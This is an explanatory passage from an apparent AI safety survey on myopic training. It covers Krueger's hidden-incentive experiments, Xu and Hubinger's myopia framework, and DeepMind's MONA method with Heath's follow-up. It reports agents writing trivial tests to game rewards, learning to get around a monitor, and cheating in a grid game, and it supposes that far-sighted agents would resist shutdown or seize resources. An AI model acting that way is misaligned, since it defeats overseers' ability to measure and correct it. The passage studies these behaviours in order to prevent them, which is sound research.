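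These learners didn't predict that cooperation would benefit them, since a single number for the chance of defecting can't represent a forecast or a target. The outer process favoured learners whose past choices had left them better off, much as natural selection favoured bacteria that prepare for maltose, so influencing the future was at most an implicit goal.

The effect can appear without an outer layer. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that stored only immediate rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Agents of this kind tend to repeat their actions, and this repetition determines which immediate rewards they see. When such an agent switches to defecting, it gets a reward of 0.5 once and then −0.5 repeatedly, so its score for defecting soon falls. Its score for cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0.

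As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also rotated the learners through several copies of the environment, so that each inherited the effects of another learner's choices instead of its own. Cooperation then fell almost to its original level. The remedy worked less well in a simulated news service, where readers became more interested in whatever topic the program put first and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked it. In this simulation, population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further.

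The researchers built this change in readers into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that real readers change this way. It does suggest that changing the training method can increase the effect even when the measure of success stays the same. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks is running an outer layer of its own. Carlsmith thinks such layers may often exert much weaker pressure than the main training process, but cites these experiments as a warning. Calling a day or a conversation an "episode" doesn't guarantee that training ignores what happens afterwards.

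### Making agents short-sighted

One response to worries about goals that extend far into the future is to build agents without such goals. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to future reward. Here "myopic" describes what an agent cares about, whereas the theorem on myopic agents concerned what they are competent at. Xu and Hubinger's main example is an agent that imitates a human. It would never give the human a simple plan now just to make the human easier to imitate later.

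In a related framework, Xu and Hubinger sort agents by what their utility is about, meaning the quantity they try to maximise. There are four basic kinds:

| Utility concerns | Example | What a far-sighted version might do |
|---|---|---|
| actions | an agent that wants a human to approve of what it does | avoid shutdown to collect more approval later |
| observations | an agent that wants its sensors to show certain things | build itself a virtual reality |
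| environmental states | an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible | seize resources to make paperclips |
| internal states | an agent that wants to be in a certain condition | alter itself directly |

The framework distinguishes having an internal state from valuing it. An agent can have a utility without any lasting state, as in Xu and Hubinger's example of an agent that cares only about twitching.

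An agent may also be myopic, meaning that it maximises only its utility at the current step. Xu and Hubinger suggest that even agents that value only their own actions might need to be myopic to be safe, since a far-sighted one has a reason to resist shutdown. But myopia may not be enough, because an agent that wants paperclips now would still be dangerous if it could seize resources quickly.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind present a training method based on myopia. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off later, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

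In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the task. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the program that follows earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests when training the model to write them, and that is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour trivial tests. In the experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests, while MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs. In two other settings, ordinary training taught agents to get around a monitor, and MONA didn't.

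MONA can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected answers. It only removes an incentive, so an agent might still acquire long-term aims in another way. The overseer also has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the cheating returned.

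MONA's performance therefore depends on the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied this in a small grid game where an agent can cheat to score twice. In the original team's released results, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. With the best version of this overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. This result is weak evidence about safety, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it may not have learned enough to cheat.

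### Training for long tasks

A larger objection is that people want agents for long tasks, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may make agents less capable. For example, the Go program AlphaGo once won with a move that top players first thought was a blunder. An agent trained on human approval would have had difficulty learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

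Carlsmith expects developers to want models that can, for example, make money for a company over the next year. Such a goal could still lie within the training episode, but Carlsmith thinks that training models for such long tasks makes goals beyond the episode more likely. Developers could partly address this by using short-sighted systems where they are good enough. Carlsmith suggests that some AI safety research might not require long-term goals.

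Dividing work into short sessions won't necessarily make training myopic, especially if the agent keeps notes. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can include several transcripts. Suppose an agent writes notes in the morning, a fresh session uses them in the afternoon, and training rewards both sessions for the day's result. Training then reinforces morning notes that help in the afternoon, even if both sessions are short. To make the training myopic, the developers would have to reward each session separately. The morning session would then have no incentive to write useful notes unless an overseer rewarded it for them.
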